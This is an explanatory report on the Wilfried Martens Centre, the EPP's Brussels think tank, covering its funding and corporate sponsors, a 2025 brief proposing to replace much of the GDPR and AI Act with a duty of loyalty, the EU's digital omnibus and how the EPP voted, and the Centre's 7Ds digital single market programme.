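# The Wilfried Martens Centre for European Studies on AI regulation and technology policy

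## What the Martens Centre is, who funds it and how it is tied to the EPP

The Wilfried Martens Centre for European Studies is the Brussels think tank of the European People's Party (EPP), a federation of national centre-right parties and the largest party in EU politics. In EU law it is a European political foundation. Such foundations are tied to a European political party, do research and political education, and get most of their money from the European Parliament. The centre's papers cover subjects such as defence, migration, taxation, climate and religion. A smaller number deal with artificial intelligence, data protection, online platforms and Chinese technology.

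Four EU laws come up repeatedly in that smaller group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, sets conditions for processing personal data and gives people rights over data about them, such as access and erasure. The AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of artificial intelligence by risk. It bans a few, puts heavy duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants, and adds separate rules for general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to act on illegal content, and the biggest platforms must also assess and reduce the wider risks they create. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest platforms may treat rivals and business customers, for example by banning them from ranking their own products above everyone else's.

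### The party, the Group and the Centre

The name EPP refers to both a party and a parliamentary group, and the Centre is distinct from both. The party brings national parties together and agrees common programmes. The EPP Group consists of the members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who sit together under the EPP name, and it amends and votes on bills. Unlike the Group, the Centre could not amend the AI Act or vote on it, and could only offer opinions.

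*Understanding European party funding*, from the European Party Funding Observatory (EPFO), a site that tracks the parties' money, dates the groups to the 1950s, when members of the Parliament's predecessor chose to sit by ideology instead of nationality. Parties followed some twenty years later, ahead of the first direct European elections in 1979, and for a long time they depended on the groups' budgets. The EU's Court of Auditors criticised that practice in 2000. A treaty change and a 2003 regulation then gave the parties their own public funding, and today a group may not give money to a party.

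A 2007 amendment to that regulation allowed each European party to have an affiliated think tank, or foundation. The EPP used the amendment to found the Centre for European Studies the same year. According to his Martens Centre profile, Tomi Huhtanen, who had started the policy journal *European View*, led the launch. In early 2014 the Centre took the name of its late founder and president, Wilfried Martens, a former prime minister of Belgium who had led the EPP for many years.

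The Centre is also tied to the EPP by law. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2025/2445* (2025), the current statute for parties and foundations, a foundation can get EU money only by applying through a European party that has at least one MEP, so the Centre could not break with the EPP and keep its grant.

### People, network and publications

Mikuláš Dzurinda, a former prime minister of Slovakia, is the Centre's president. Huhtanen runs it as executive director, Peter Hefele is policy director, and Klaus Welle, once the European Parliament's top official, chairs the Academic Council. The Martens Centre's *Activity Report 2025* (2026) also lists an eight-member Executive Board, which drafts the annual programme and supervises the finances. Its members include Joseph Daul, a former EPP president; Antonio López-Istúriz White, a former secretary-general of the party; and Roberta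 Metsola, the President of the European Parliament.

Dimitar Lilkov, a senior research officer, is the Centre's main specialist on technology. He hosts *Brussels Bytes*, a podcast on digital policy, online privacy and financial technology, and edits most of the technology briefs that outsiders write for the Centre. In 2025 these included papers on China's space programme, Chinese electric vehicles, the EU's next research budget and reforming the GDPR and the AI Act together. Lilkov works without a dedicated department, and digital policy is not one of the Centre's six research clusters, which are party structures and EU institutions; economic and social policy; foreign policy; environment and energy; values and religion; and "new societal challenges". Of the 36 publications the Centre counts for 2025, one has AI in its title.

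The Martens Centre's small staff works with a much bigger network. Its member foundations are the think tanks of the EPP's national parties, including large and well-known ones such as Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation and Hanns Seidel Foundation. The Centre counts 33 member foundations on one page of its report and 32 on another, plus 22 partner organisations. Together they ran 67 joint projects in 2025, while the Centre held 23 events by itself. Most of the joint projects were seminars and conferences on enlargement, security or migration.

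The Centre publishes short "In Brief" notes, policy briefs, longer research papers and edited books. *European View* appears twice a year, with one theme per issue, and includes articles by academics and by serving politicians, including prime ministers. The publications carry a notice that leaves sole responsibility with the authors, so the views in them are not necessarily the Centre's. The typical technology brief has an outside author and a staff editor, and Lilkov may be named on the cover only as the editor.

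### Who pays

The EU budget can cover up to 95% of a foundation's eligible costs, and the foundation has to find the rest elsewhere. The November 2025 regulation cut the share of costs that parties must raise themselves from 10% to 5%, to match the rate that already applied to foundations.

On 6 May 2026 the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee voted 40 to 6 to ask for a law raising the ceiling on EU funding from 95% to 100%, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in favour of EU budget covering entire budget of European political*. Loránt Vincze, one of the two MEPs who drafted the text, belongs to the EPP. The full Parliament adopted a resolution on the subject, *European political parties and foundations* (2026), on 16 June. The resolution does not change the law, so the 95% ceiling stands until the Commission proposes a change and the legislators pass it.

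It is harder to find out from the Centre how much money it receives. Its annual report includes no accounts or list of donors. The EPP's own grant is separate and does not go to the Centre, but it gives a sense of the sums involved in this kind of EU funding. For 2025 the Parliament set aside €46 million for all European parties. It divided a tenth equally among the twelve that qualified and the rest according to their numbers of MEPs. The EPP had 182 of the 643 MEPs who counted, so by EPFO's figures it could claim about €11.7 million on top of a lump sum of €383,333, or roughly €12.1 million in all.

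DonationWatch, a website that compiles political donations, lists AT&T Global Network Services, Microsoft and Apple as the Centre's biggest known corporate sponsors. These sponsorships should be treated as probable, because the names don't come from the official record kept by the Authority for European political parties and foundations, the EU body that registers these organisations and can fine them. The names alone also don't show how much each company gave or in which years. The amounts are unlikely to be large. According to EPFO, a company may donate at most €18,000 a year to a European party, and the 2014 regulation applied the same ceiling to foundations.

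The Martens Centre's funding raises an obvious concern, because the think tank takes money from big technology firms while writing about how the EU should regulate them and advising the largest party in the Parliament. The same firms already spend heavily on lobbying. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, reported research by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which put the industry's annual lobbying spending in Brussels at €151 million, more than 50% higher than four years earlier. Microsoft and Apple accounted for €7 million each.

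The natural reply is that €18,000 cannot buy much of an organisation that lives on public funds. I think... 

that is about half right. A donation does count towards the 5% that a foundation must raise before it can draw the other 95%, so at the margin €18,000 from a company can support up to €342,000 of public grant. Against that, contributions from member foundations can do the same job, and no single donor is hard to replace.

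Sponsors' access to policymakers is a better reason for concern. At the Centre's European Ideas Forum in December 2025, representatives of Microsoft and Qualcomm spoke on connectivity and digital sovereignty, meaning the EU's ability to make its own choices about the technologies it depends on. Metsola and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, were on the same two-day programme. Microsoft has an obvious commercial interest in how Europeans define digital sovereignty. This does not prove that a sponsor has shaped a paper, and there is evidence against it in at least one publication, the 2025 brief on the GDPR and the AI Act, which recommends strict rules for the organisations that hold the most data.

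### How ideas are meant to reach the party

The Martens Centre describes its job as helping to prepare EPP programmes and policy documents. It does much of this in person, including at Net@Work, a meeting of the member foundations held alongside the EPP's congress, and at Think-In, a yearly retreat where politicians and researchers meet in small groups. In the foreword to the Centre's annual report, its president, Dzurinda, writes that it has moved "closer than ever to the levers of EU policy", and cites its contributions to the Commission's 2025 defence white paper. This is weak evidence of influence because a president has reason to present his own organisation favourably. He also makes no comparable claim about digital law.

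The Centre's most direct channel to the party is written advice. In October 2025 it published *Strategic Policy Recommendations for the European People's Party*, in which Dzurinda, Hefele and colleagues (2025) advised EPP leaders on the rest of the legislative term. Dzurinda presents the recommendations as the Centre's own, although the imprint carries the usual notice that the authors bear sole responsibility. Six chapters follow his introduction, on climate, competitiveness, migration, demography, defence and the extreme right. None is on AI or digital policy, and Lilkov, the digital specialist, wrote the one on climate.

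Eoin Drea, the Centre's economist, barely discusses technology in his chapter on competitiveness, where the subject would most naturally belong. He mentions telecoms policy once, in a list of single-market weaknesses. He puts the cost of bureaucracy at €150 billion a year and calls for simpler regulation, but doesn't name a digital law. His seven recommendations deal with income tax, the tax base, a budget office for the Parliament, banking union, capital markets, trade deals and joint EU borrowing. Only the budget office has much bearing on technology, and only indirectly, because it would estimate the cost of every bill that a full parliamentary committee approves, including any future bill on AI.

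The other chapters contain only brief references to technology. Hefele suggests using AI to trace migration and spot population trends, which is the document's only mention of AI. Lilkov notes that digital infrastructure and quantum computing will need ever more energy. Dzurinda wants the single market to make use of "digitalisation, cutting-edge technologies" but does not elaborate.

The Centre left technology out when it had to choose what to put before the party in its own name. Of the seven fields in the 7Ds, its wider policy programme, Dzurinda and colleagues gave no chapter to digitalisation or to de-risking, the reduction of dangerous dependence on countries such as China. The earlier coverage of digitalisation in the 7Ds is a weak explanation for the gap, because debt, decarbonisation, defence and demography are also among the seven, and Dzurinda and colleagues covered all four again.

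### What "centre-right" means here

The Centre exists to promote "Christian Democrat, conservative and like-minded political values". Christian Democracy is the tradition of Robert Schuman, Konrad Adenauer and Alcide De Gasperi, the post-war leaders who began European integration, and it draws heavily on Catholic social teaching. Two Christian Democratic ideas appear in the Centre's policy papers. Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should act only where a lower one cannot do the job. The social market economy, a German post-war idea, combines competitive markets with firm rules and social insurance. Dzurinda argues that rising taxes have made the public lose trust in it.

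Subsidiarity can support arguments for either more or less EU power. In a single recommendation, Dzurinda asks the EU to give up national vetoes in foreign policy and to leave culture and education to the member states. Federico Ottavio Reho, the Centre's strategic coordinator, wants national powers protected wherever EU harmonisation is unnecessary. Applied to technology, the principle could support fewer EU rules, or a single EU rulebook on the ground that 27 national ones would split the market. A Martens Centre author's support for subsidiarity is therefore not enough to predict their position on the AI Act.

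In 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter on doctrine) whose official theme is artificial intelligence. In *Between Babel and Power Politics*, Reho (2026) reads it instead as a text about international order and finds two temptations in it. The first is the Tower of Babel, the belief that a single technocratic model can fit the whole world. Reho identifies this with the West's attempt after the Cold War to spread liberal democracy and market capitalism everywhere. The second is raw power politics, in which states fight to keep or seize supremacy.

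Reho uses history to find a position between them. The diplomats at the Congress of Vienna, after Napoleon, learned that order needs a balance of power and an agreed idea of legitimacy. Christian critics at the time, including Friedrich Schlegel and Joseph Görres, objected that the system had no ethical foundation. Reho argues that Europe provided one only after 1945, above all in the Schuman Declaration, which turned French national interest towards reconciliation with Germany. He concludes that order depends on power, legitimacy and ethics together, and that all three are now under strain.

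Reho's argument is serious, but slightly awkward for a think tank whose president calls its commitment to the transatlantic bond "unshakeable", because the hubris Reho condemns was largely American. His only practical conclusion is that Catholics should support a common European defence and act as its conscience. He proposes nothing about AI, although the encyclical's principle of human dignity could support a rule about automated decisions at least as easily as a doctrine of defence.

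## The proposal to rewrite the GDPR and the AI Act together

In *Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act*, published by the Martens Centre on 5 December 2025, Jan Czarnocki (2025) argued that the EU should rebuild the GDPR around a single broad duty of loyalty, and could then delete the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Czarnocki is a doctoral researcher in technology law at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and has worked for the Centre and for the EPP's secretariat in the Parliament. He also runs a firm that advises data and AI startups, which would be among the main beneficiaries of his plan. The brief carries the usual notice that its author alone is responsible for it.

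Michał Boni had a different starting point in *Artificial Intelligence and Governance*, an earlier Martens Centre paper written during the Covid-19 pandemic. He asked whether humans could keep control of AI or whether it would take control of them. In announcing the paper, the Centre called for a governance model founded in law, with democratic oversight open to all stakeholders. Boni cared more about multiplying AI's opportunities than about containing it, and pointed to its usefulness against the virus. By 2025 the EU had an AI law, and Czarnocki was asking how much of it to keep.

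### Data power

Czarnocki concludes in favour of deregulation, but he also harshly criticises big technology firms. He objects to their "data power", the ability to profile and manipulate people and shape their opinions and actions. A company gains this power by combining control of data, AI systems and the online environments where people spend their time.

Czarnocki explains the mechanism with his own concept of the "predictive token". A social media company's software estimates how likely a user is to do something, such as keep scrolling. It then changes the user's surroundings to make that more likely, and shows a piece of content as the final prompt. If the user leaves anyway, the software learns from the failure and tries a new version. He sees the same loop in a campaign that targets swing voters and in a state that tracks dissidents.

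Platforms earn money from attention, so they have a reason to show whatever stirs strong emotions and little reason to show people views they dislike. Czarnocki concludes that data power threatens democracy as well as privacy. The incentive is real, but his evidence for the size of the damage is thin. He cites one popular book, Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, for the claim that online environments erode people's cognitive abilities and contribute to depression. He supports the claim that feeds favour extreme emotion by inviting the reader to try TikTok for an hour.

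### What he thinks is wrong with the two laws

Czarnocki's main complaint is that the GDPR and the AI Act are poorly targeted. He approves of how the DSA and DMA put their heaviest duties on the largest platforms. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, and he thinks the AI Act also covers too many companies that could do little harm. Large firms can afford the lawyers, so he believes both laws may protect the companies they were supposed to restrain.

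His four more specific objections to the GDPR are the best part of the diagnosis. The law relies on consent, but people cannot know what they are agreeing to when their data will pass through a dozen systems they have never heard of. One person's data also helps companies profile other people, who never consented. Companies that pass data along must sign contracts with each other, yet a subcontractor far down the chain knows little about why the data was collected. Finally, a company can skip consent by claiming a "legitimate interest", meaning that its reasons for using the data outweigh the rights of the people concerned. The company makes this judgement itself and does not have to publish it.

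His case against the AI Act is weaker. He does not estimate compliance costs, and he calls the competitive disadvantage "marginal yet significant". He also wrongly claims that the Act applies the same stringent scheme to the entire market. Meyers (2025), of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, points out in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that most AI applications will count as low-risk and face very few obligations. Meyers finds the risk categories crude because they cover all AI that evaluates learning outcomes in education. But he expects high-risk uses to be a small minority, and thinks other factors explain more of Europe's poor growth than regulation does.

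*The EU has let US tech giants run riot*, published by the European Policy Centre (EPC), another Brussels think tank, offers the opposite diagnosis, that the EU boasts about its rules and then neglects to enforce them. The GDPR already says that data given for one purpose may not automatically be used for another, and the article accuses Meta of ignoring this across its businesses. It adds that enforcing this one principle would effectively break up every American technology giant. That claim seems too strong, but the point about enforcement is a problem for Czarnocki, because if regulators have failed to apply a fairly precise rule to Meta, they are unlikely to do better with a vaguer one.

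### What loyalty would require

The duty of loyalty comes from two American privacy scholars, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, and resembles the duty of a lawyer or trustee. People who hand over their data make themselves vulnerable, so whoever receives it must act in their best interests and not exploit what the data reveals. Czarnocki extends the duty to people who are affected by a company's data processing without having given it any data, and to the public at large.

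Companies would rely mainly on legitimate interest as their legal ground for using data, rather than starting by asking for consent. They would have to write down how their processing serves or endangers the people affected, and this one assessment would replace most of the GDPR's paperwork. Consent and contract would remain as legal grounds for doubtful cases. Contracts between companies and their data subcontractors would no longer be compulsory, because the duty would bind anyone in the world who accepts EU citizens' data.

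The duty gets stricter as data power grows. Czarnocki would presume that a company has significant data power, and leave it to prove otherwise, if it meets any of these tests:

- It is a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA.
- It is a "gatekeeper" under the DMA.
- It supplies or uses high-risk AI on a significant scale, or other automated decision systems that significantly affect people's rights and life prospects.

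Companies that meet a test would have to publish their assessments. Other companies would have lighter duties and would be presumed to comply if they chose to follow an approved code for their industry. For startups, following a recognised security standard could create the same presumption for technical requirements.

Czarnocki argues that this would make two chapters of the AI Act redundant. One covers high-risk systems, such as software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. Their suppliers must meet requirements that include rigorous testing and human supervision, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. The other covers general-purpose models and sets stricter rules for those that pose "systemic" risks.

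He would keep the Act's list of banned practices and extend it to AI designed to exploit known cognitive biases or trap people in manipulative loops, whatever the technique. He would also require plain-language notices wherever AI is used to steer behaviour, and permanent labels on all synthetic media.

### An illustration: a clinic and a platform

A hypothetical clinic with five doctors buys its booking software from a small supplier. The software stores names, phone numbers and reasons for visits. The GDPR currently requires a contract between the clinic and the supplier to govern the data. Czarnocki's plan would remove that requirement and have each of them assess how its use of the data could hurt patients. Appointment reminders would easily pass this assessment, but selling advertisers a list of patients who booked fertility appointments would fail, even if every patient had ticked a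 box to consent.

Suppose the software predicts which patients will miss their appointments and double-books their slots. Most patients are seen sooner, but the ones it flags, who may be poor or chronically ill, wait longer when they do turn up. The clinic owes loyalty to both groups, and that duty doesn't determine whose interests should come first.

The example at the other extreme is a hypothetical video platform with 100 million European users. It counts as very large under the DSA, so regulators presume that it has data power. Its software detects that a teenager who watches sad videos after midnight will keep watching if it shows more of them. Showing more of them exploits a vulnerability, which the loyalty requirement forbids. Under Czarnocki's longer list of bans, a system designed to do this could be illegal outright.

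A harder case is an adult who watches for two hours, enjoys it and regrets the lost sleep. The platform earns more the longer she stays, so a strict reading of loyalty would threaten its whole business. A lenient reading would change very little.

### Can anyone enforce "best interests"?

Czarnocki uses two very different versions of the duty without choosing between them. In some places a company must act in people's best interests, while in others it must only refrain from abusing or harming them. A bank that refuses a loan to someone who probably can't repay it has not abused the applicant, but the applicant might well dispute that the bank acted in their best interests. The weaker version bans exploitation, and courts could probably work with it. The stronger version would require regulators to decide what is good for people, including what they should watch and read, and it is odd for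 an author at a centre-right think tank to propose giving regulators that power.

The comparison with lawyers is also limited. A lawyer acts for a particular client under rules about conflicts of interest, while a platform has millions of users who want incompatible things. Czarnocki adds the general public to these users.

His answer is to let industry and regulators write codes that turn loyalty into concrete requirements for each sector. The EU recently tried something similar with a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop, according to the EPC policy brief *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025). Campaigners accused the Commission of giving industry privileged access, and the final draft dropped protection for whistleblowers. Meyers, by contrast, worried that civil society had too much say for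 the drafters to find the most efficient solutions. A loyalty code would invite a worse dispute, because its drafters would be deciding what the duty itself means.

The first two tests for data power are easy to apply because they borrow existing EU designations. The third refers to high-risk systems "as defined by the AI Act", in the chapter that Czarnocki wants to repeal. He notices the problem and adds that this part assumes no change to the Act. After the repeal, the third test would cover only other automated decision systems, with no minimum scale, so a three-person startup that screens job applicants could face the same presumption as Google. Czarnocki also names no authority to decide which companies hold data power. If national regulators did it, they might well disagree, as Meyers says they have over the GDPR.

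Small companies might not find this simpler either. Czarnocki wants compliance to become an argument about what is "legally and morally right and wrong in the digital world", but a startup without a lawyer might prefer a checklist. He concedes that the details need much more study, which is a serious gap in a plan that would delete the existing rules and rely on the new one. The duty looks most useful as an extra restraint on companies that the EU has already singled out.

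### Harms that involve no personal data

The case for repeal rests on the claim that all AI research and development involves personal data, so that the duty of loyalty would always apply. This is false, since an engineer can train a model to predict turbine wear from sensor readings alone. Czarnocki partly addresses this by proposing that the duty also apply to systems trained without EU citizens' data, according to their impact in the EU. In a footnote he acknowledges that the law may have to regulate more than personal data, but he does not pursue the question.

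A model trained on personal data can cause harm that has nothing to do with that data. For example, developers train chatbots on text full of people's names, but if a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the victims' complaint is not about how anyone handled their data.

Torchio and Goodger defend strict rules for general-purpose models, warning that lax rules could help malicious actors mount cyberattacks, develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or spread disinformation. They welcome the code's requirement that outside evaluators assess newly released models with systemic risks, although models that are "similarly safe" to ones that already comply are exempt. Developers do not have to give regulators a full report until they release a model, which may be too late, so Torchio and Goodger want interim reports before release. They would also bring back whistleblower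 protection and hire more technical experts for the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

Meyers has some sympathy for critics of this part of the Act. Legislators added it late in the negotiations, influenced by ChatGPT's release, and it assumes a simple supply chain in which a model's maker can vouch for it, but developers often train models on other models' output. He would address this through clear guidance and proportionate enforcement. That seems better than repeal, which would remove the legal basis for outside evaluation of weapons and hacking risks, because a duty of loyalty provides no equivalent.

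Czarnocki does not discuss these dangers. His brief treats AI as a tool that powerful companies use on the public, and it does not address Boni's earlier question of whether people could lose control of an advanced system. The newest titles in the Martens Centre's *Publications* list in September 2026 included one tagged "AI". It was Reho's brief on the papal encyclical, and it makes no proposals on the subject.

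### What the digital omnibus changed

The Commission had published its own plan, the digital omnibus, on 19 November 2025, sixteen days before Czarnocki's brief. It included one bill on the AI Act and another on the GDPR and other data laws.

The AI bill is now law and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission had proposed giving companies that use high-risk AI until December 2027 instead of August 2026, as Euronews (2025) reported. The final text sets the deadline at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. The European Parliament said the delay was needed so that technical standards and support would be ready first. Machinery makers now have to follow only their own industry's safety rules, and some exemptions for small companies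 also cover slightly larger ones.

The omnibus is much more modest than what Czarnocki wanted. The EU postponed the high-risk rules but did not repeal them, kept the rules on general-purpose models, and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. It came closer to his position on prohibitions. The omnibus bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or fake sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. He favours bans defined by the harm done, as this one is, though it does not cover manipulation or addictive design.

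The GDPR bill, still unfinished in early December 2026, overlaps more with Czarnocki's plan. The Commission wants to make explicit in the law that companies can have a legitimate interest in using personal data to develop and operate AI. Pinsent Masons noted that this would not give them an automatic right to do so. Czarnocki also wants to rely on legitimate interest, but he would attach the duty of loyalty to it and make the most powerful companies publish their reasoning. Without those conditions, the change could help Meta as much as it helps any startup.

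The Commission also proposed to exempt companies from some GDPR duties when they hold coded data that they cannot feasibly trace back to individuals. This conflicts with Czarnocki's view that protection should extend to people affected by data that isn't about them. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states' governments agreed their position in October 2026 and chose to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data.

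### How the EPP Group argued and voted

The EPP Group helped shape AI law well before the omnibus. Axel Voss, a German EPP member, wrote the final report of AIDA, the Parliament's special committee on AI, which studied the technology for two years. Virkkunen, now the digital commissioner, was a substitute member of the committee. In its later account of the committee, the group says it developed ideas for protecting people from risky AI in banks, schools and workplaces, and that its approach "greatly influenced" the AI Act. It also says it pushed for research and open-source exemptions and for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under supervision.

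Party groups have good reason to exaggerate their influence, but this one was taking credit for protections that Czarnocki would repeal, since many of the Act's high-risk rules apply in banks, schools and workplaces. The Group had also insisted that standards be ready before the Act came into force. They were not, and this became the main argument for delay.

In the omnibus talks, the EPP Group asked for more time and less duplication. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member and one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, described the result as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Voss defended the new ban in the Group's *Agreement reached* (2026), saying the negotiators had taken care "not to regulate technology as such, but rather its harmful applications". This view is close to Czarnocki's, but neither Voss nor Kokalari was asking to remove the high-risk chapter.

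In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI omnibus by 569 votes to 45, but in late April a twelve-hour session with the member states ended without a deal. The Greens, political rivals of the EPP, accused it in *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (Greens/EFA, 2026) of delaying for hours and then stalling the talks with far-right support, on orders from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen. The Conservatives, to the EPP's right, complained in *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators* (ECR Group) that the EPP talked about cutting red tape and then voted differently.

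Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows 167 EPP members in favour, none against and one abstaining. Most of the other votes in favour came from the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens. Most Conservatives and most members of the far-right Patriots group abstained.

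It has been less united on data protection. In early December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that the Parliament had paused its negotiations on the digital omnibus because of conflicts inside the EPP Group.

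## The 7Ds programme for the digital single market and online platforms

The Martens Centre made its broadest statement on digital policy in the 7Ds, the programme it prepared for the European centre-right ahead of the 2024–2029 EU term. The programme predates Czarnocki's brief, which dealt with two laws. Most of the programme's digital part concerns the digital single market, the long-running attempt to let a company sell software or online services across the EU as easily as it does at home.

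### From 175 proposals to a set of expert papers

Klaus Welle led the project. The Centre released a first version in April 2023 and revised it after consultations. *The 7Ds for Sustainability* (2023) made 175 proposals across the seven fields. All seven are linked by sustainability, which here means that politicians should balance the needs of people alive now against those of later generations. This idea suits public debt better than online services. Welle's reason for including digitalisation is simply that Europe must embrace it to stay competitive.

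Seven short papers followed in April 2024, mostly by outside experts, and the Martens Centre's *7Ds In Depth* (2024) collected them in June. Peter Hefele introduced the one on digital policy, "Digitalisation in Depth", which has five chapters:

- Amelia Andersdotter, a former MEP who advises the Swedish cloud company Safespring, wrote on infrastructure and hardware.
- Milda Kaklauskaitė, of the European Cyber Security Organisation, wrote on the single market.
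- Žiga Turk, a professor in Ljubljana and former Slovenian minister, wrote on research and technology.
- Anastas Punev, a lawyer who teaches at Sofia University, wrote on AI.
- Dimitar Lilkov, the Centre's own specialist, wrote on international policy.

Each chapter consists of a page of argument and a grid of nine projects. Most project descriptions are a few sentences long and include no cost estimate, and many don't specify who should act. Two contributors also propose measures that would help their own industries. Kaklauskaitė, who used to work for the Centre, wants a public–private investment fund for cybersecurity and procurement rules that favour European security firms. Andersdotter wants governments to support European technology through what they buy, even at some risk of failure. Neither considers that hospitals or ministries might pay more for a worse product as a result.

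"Digitalisation Extended", the digital part of the Martens Centre's *The 7Ds* (2024), came out on 30 December 2024 with the same five authors and almost the same introduction. The AI Act was in force by then, and Punev's chapter had a new title about implementing it.

### The diagnosis

Hefele blames piecemeal laws and an unfinished single market for inconsistent regulation, gaps in infrastructure, low investment and weak security. In *Technological sovereignty*, an article for the project, Lilkov (2023) calls a lack of scale the main cause. The EU's digital market has more than 400 million people but is still divided along national borders, which he attributes to regulatory protectionism and the rival interests of national champions.

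Lilkov cites many figures to show that Europe is behind. Only two of the twenty largest technology companies in 2022 were European, and only four EU capitals made a list of the thirty best cities for start-ups. More than 60% of European companies reported trouble filling technology jobs. But the figures would look much the same if the main cause were scarce venture capital or the EU's 24 official languages. Neither Lilkov nor the 2024 paper estimates how much of the gap comes from fragmented law.

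A shortage of cables is also only part of the connectivity problem. Lilkov reported that about 70% of households could get gigabit speeds, with far lower coverage in the countryside. The following year, the European Commission (2024) put average take-up of gigabit connections at only 18.5%. Many people who could get a gigabit line evidently don't think it is worth paying for, so building more lines will help less than the coverage figures suggest.

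Lilkov calls the EU's technology rule-making laudable but complains that enforcement is weak. He cites the GDPR, where national authorities lack staff and a few handle a disproportionate share of the cases. He also thinks good rules do little for Europe's standing if its companies can't compete. He wanted the 2024–2029 term to be about "deepening rather than widening", which meant enforcing the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act while cutting red tape for small companies.

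### The main proposals and what has happened since

**A European company form.** Kaklauskaitė would create an "EU Company" status, so that a start-up could expand into other member states without setting up a new entity and learning new company rules in each. This would require EU legislation, which the Commission would have to propose. Ursula von der Leyen promised a similar bill, called "EU Inc.", in January 2026. The idea had many other supporters by then, so the Centre deserves little of the credit. Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund, notes in the foreword to *Building One Europe, One Market* (2026) that others had already written a lot about the digital single market, including the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi in 2024. In June 2026, Sitra still found bottlenecks and proposed four new priorities for clearing them.

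Kaklauskaitė also wants to complete the Capital Markets Union, the EU's project for letting investment flow freely across borders. She would encourage pension funds to back venture capital and bring national insolvency laws closer together, so that a foreign investor knows what happens if a start-up fails. These changes could matter more than the new company form, but they are harder to make because national governments guard their pension and insolvency systems.

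**Data sharing.** Kaklauskaitė proposes helping smaller companies pool and share non-sensitive data, which the largest firms already have in bulk. She doesn't define "non-sensitive" or say whether companies that hold useful data would have to share it. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires companies to share data in some cases. For example, they must give users of connected devices access to the data those devices record. The EU also funds data sharing. In its Digital Europe work programme for 2025–2027, the European Commission (2025) planned to move its "data spaces", shared arrangements for exchanging data within a field, from preparation to deployment.

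**AI governance.** Punev feared that the AI Act would repeat the failure of the GDPR, which he says millions of small companies reportedly never complied with. He asked the EU to check whether small companies could cope before the Act took effect, to reconsider the size of its fines, and to consider exempting decentralised open-source models from some duties. Otherwise, a model with many uses could be classed as high-risk because of one of them, and its developers would have to keep ten years of documentation. He also wanted a law on who pays when an AI system causes harm, and stronger rights for users.

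His worry about readiness was well founded. Ten months before the high-risk rules were due to apply, Toffaletti complained in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that technical standards, guidance, national authorities and test environments were still missing. He speaks for a lobby of small digital companies, but the legislators accepted much the same argument when they postponed those rules in the digital omnibus. On liability, the EU took the opposite course, and the Commission withdrew its AI liability bill in 2025.

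Punev's advice is not quite consistent, though. He would promote the Act abroad as a global first while playing down its penalties. In the next box of the grid, he recommends a more "vertical" approach, meaning separate rules for particular uses of AI, and cites China's pragmatic model. Following this second recommendation would move the EU away from the law it was asking others to copy.

**Secure networks.** Andersdotter would require every national network to have at least two equipment suppliers from two different countries, so that one company's failure could not take the whole network down. Manufacturers could certify their own products against exact standards, but would face a recall if the products fell short. Self-certification is one of the better ideas in the programme, because official certification can take longer than a product stays on the market. Lilkov would go further and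 give the Commission more power to keep high-risk suppliers out of critical infrastructure. ECDPM's *Sovereignty in European international digital policy* described an EU package, expected by summer 2026, that would make security a factor in procurement decisions, notably for cloud computing. On semiconductors, Lilkov wants member states to cooperate more closely to raise Europe's share of the world market and secure its supply of advanced chips, building on the €43 billion the EU had dedicated to the field.

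On competition, the 2024 authors propose no change to the DMA. Turk comes closest to the subject in a project that asks for both a review to lighten regulation of the digital industry and deeper rules to stop monopolies from shutting out new companies. The two aims are compatible if the deeper rules apply only to dominant firms, as the DMA's do.

**Partnership with the United States.** Lilkov relied heavily on the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for agreeing standards and coordinating export controls, although he warned in 2023 that the United States should not use it to weaken European regulation. This part of the programme has aged worst. *The End of the Atlantic Era?*, a later Martens Centre paper by Teodoras Žukas, describes a profound crisis in transatlantic relations since early 2025 and a more transactional United States.

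### Public money for research

Turk, Hefele, Lilkov and Kaklauskaitė agree that Europe should get more out of its research, but not on how much the state should spend. Turk says that the United States invests about four times as much as Europe in information technology research. He asks for funded incubators, but also quotes with approval a thirty-year-old report to the EU that called for an entrepreneurial mentality and not "more public money, financial assistance, subsidies, dirigisme, or protectionism". Hefele wants joint European funding for breakthrough research. Lilkov wants a European version of DARPA, the American defence research agency, and Kaklauskaitė suggests tax breaks for large companies that buy from European start-ups.

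Craig Willy's 2025 brief for the Martens Centre, *Horizon: Competitiveness*, discusses FP10, the EU research programme due to replace Horizon Europe after 2027. Willy presents FP10 as a way to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and strategic autonomy as well as its science, which is also how Hefele and Lilkov justify spending on research. Turk has since written on digital equality. Lilkov found Germany and Italy among the weakest performers in basic digital skills, so inequality in these skills across the EU does not follow the usual divide between East and West.

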